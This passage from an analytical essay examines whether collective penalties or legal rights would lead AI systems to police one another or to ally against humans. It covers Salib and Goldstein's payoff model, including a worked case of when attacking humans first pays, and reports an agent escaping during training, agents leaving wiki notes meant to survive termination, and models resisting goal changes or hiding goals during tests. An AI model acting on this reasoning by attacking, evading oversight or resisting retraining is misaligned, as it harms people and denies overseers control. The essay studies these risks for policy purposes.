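Promising not to shut down well-behaved systems might not reliably keep them from joining an alliance. Salib and Goldstein examine a legal right of this kind, under which humans could still make an AI work for them but would face a penalty for deleting it. In their example, an AI gets 1,500 if it obeys while humans exploit it and 1,000 if it fights back, so it obeys. If it got only 900 for obeying, it would fight. Humans would also gain by withdrawing the right later, and the AI would know that.

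Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs something to lose, by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A system that earned computing time by trading with people would lose that income if it attacked them. Humans could then match penalties to offences, with small fines for small breaches and exclusion from some kinds of business for larger ones. AIs would gain from good conduct, so they would have the assurance that they lack without such rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that even then, mutual attack would remain an equilibrium alongside cooperation, because each side would cooperate only if it expected the other to.

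Their proposal doesn't fully solve the problem of assurance. They think that if some AIs did something very frightening, such as trying and failing to disempower humanity, people would probably agree that it was no longer safe to share the world with AIs. They also think AI rights would be unlikely to prevent a response. They offer this as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early, but it also means a system could lose its rights because of what another system did.

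The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses the payoffs in its appendix to show how much this matters. A system that trades honestly for three rounds gains 4 in each, or 12 in all, which is more than the 10 it would gain by permanently disabling humans at the start. Now suppose that after each round there is a 20 percent chance that humans end all trade with AIs because of another system's offence. Three rounds of honest trade are then worth 4 + 3.2 + 2.56, or 9.76 on average, so attacking first becomes slightly better. If trade could continue indefinitely, attacking first would be better only if the risk were more than 40 percent per round.

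Rewards for reporting could also divide AI systems. A company might promise to keep running any system that reported another's misconduct, so that the informer gained while the offender lost. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* doubts that such offers would tempt superintelligent systems, since any reward would be trivial compared with a share of everything humans control. Present-day agents can't offer one another such a share. But a system might encourage an offence in order to report it, a danger Arlen and Kraakman also saw in paying companies for reports.

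### What AI systems know and can expect

The agents on OpenAI's message board could read one another's plans, but an agent working alone may know nothing about any other. Business Standard's account of the September escape mentions no other agent that could have seen it. A measure against AI systems in general would therefore mostly affect systems that had no chance to learn of the offence. But their isolation also makes an alliance harder, because a system can't coordinate with others it can't contact.

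Developers can give a system this knowledge by making it a monitor and telling it what to look for and whom to alert. A collective penalty would provide neither piece of information. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and says it is spending much more computing power on monitoring its models' written reasoning.

A report still helps only if somebody acts on it. In September, OpenAI's training run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and there was confusion about whether to stop it at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

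The September pause covered all of OpenAI's most capable models, so good conduct was no guarantee that a model would be spared. Even without a pause, companies routinely replace older software with better versions, so good conduct alone can't keep a model in use. A company could more believably make a narrower promise, such as keeping a system that reported the misconduct running during the investigation.

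How a system interprets human intentions depends on its training, instructions and whatever it can read. A model that read OpenAI's report might conclude that the company was fixing a fault in its own controls and was not hostile to AI. But Condon notes that OpenAI also expects to pause again as AI develops, so the model might equally expect more interruptions whatever it did. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could show their intentions more convincingly by granting AIs rights before they become dangerous. This would be more believable than a statement because people would have to give something up.

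Present-day systems therefore fit neither prediction well. Most lack the knowledge and assurance they would need to police one another, and it isn't clear that they have the lasting goals an alliance would need. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak for the conflict they describe, because people can control them. A blanket response would probably interrupt these systems' work without making them police one another or unite. The risk of their uniting would be greater if they remembered past penalties, could communicate privately and expected to suffer however they behaved. A threat to all such systems, unlike a selective penalty, would give them a reason to cooperate against people.

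### Where the human analogy fails

Unlike punished villagers, many agents begin each run with no memory of earlier penalties, though they can store information elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents posting notes on a public wiki that were meant to survive if the agents were terminated. Later models may also learn about a penalty from news reports in their training data.

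A penalty in training makes a behaviour less likely whether or not the model expected the penalty, whereas a threat deters only someone who expects to be punished. Retraining every system after one offence could therefore change how they all behave without deterring any of them.

Such training can also be incomplete. OpenAI said that its reward signal already correctly penalised what the September agent did, but the agent did it anyway, and the company decided not to resume training that model. Training was still under way when the agent escaped, so the penalty might still have worked with more of it.

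A model that foresees retraining may try to avoid it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted changes to their goals, and research showing that some may hide unwanted goals during safety tests. A model that expected retraining because of another system's offence would have a similar reason to hide its goals, even though it hadn't offended.

Copies make it harder to say which systems are innocent. If one copy of a model breaks into a company's servers, the others would probably have done much the same, so withdrawing all of them is more like recalling a car with faulty brakes than punishing a village. This reasoning supports measures against one model, and perhaps others trained in the same way, but not against AI in general. In the peer-preservation experiments, for instance, different models behaved quite differently towards a peer facing shutdown. Copies may also be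 bad at policing each other, because a copy that would have made the same choice may see nothing wrong with it.

A well-aligned system, one with the goals its developers intended, would report serious misconduct without any threat, so punishing it along with the offender can't improve its conduct and removes a system that could have helped. A badly misaligned system might conceal misconduct whatever the penalty. A collective threat could lead systems to police each other only if they fall between these two cases, act to keep themselves running, can do something about the offender, and expect to be spared if they do. Protecting the individual system that reports would give even these systems the same incentive without harming the rest.

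The companies that own AI systems resemble a punished village more closely than the systems do. They remember past penalties, know a lot about their own models and have money at stake. OpenAI says that raising its security standards has already been very costly and has delayed its research. If a government paused every company's models after one company's accident, each company would have a reason to press the others for better safeguards. Each would also have a reason to hide its own accidents, and the companies might lobby together against the government. A company would have more reason to improve its systems if it could resume once inspectors had cleared them than if it had to wait until the whole industry was safe.
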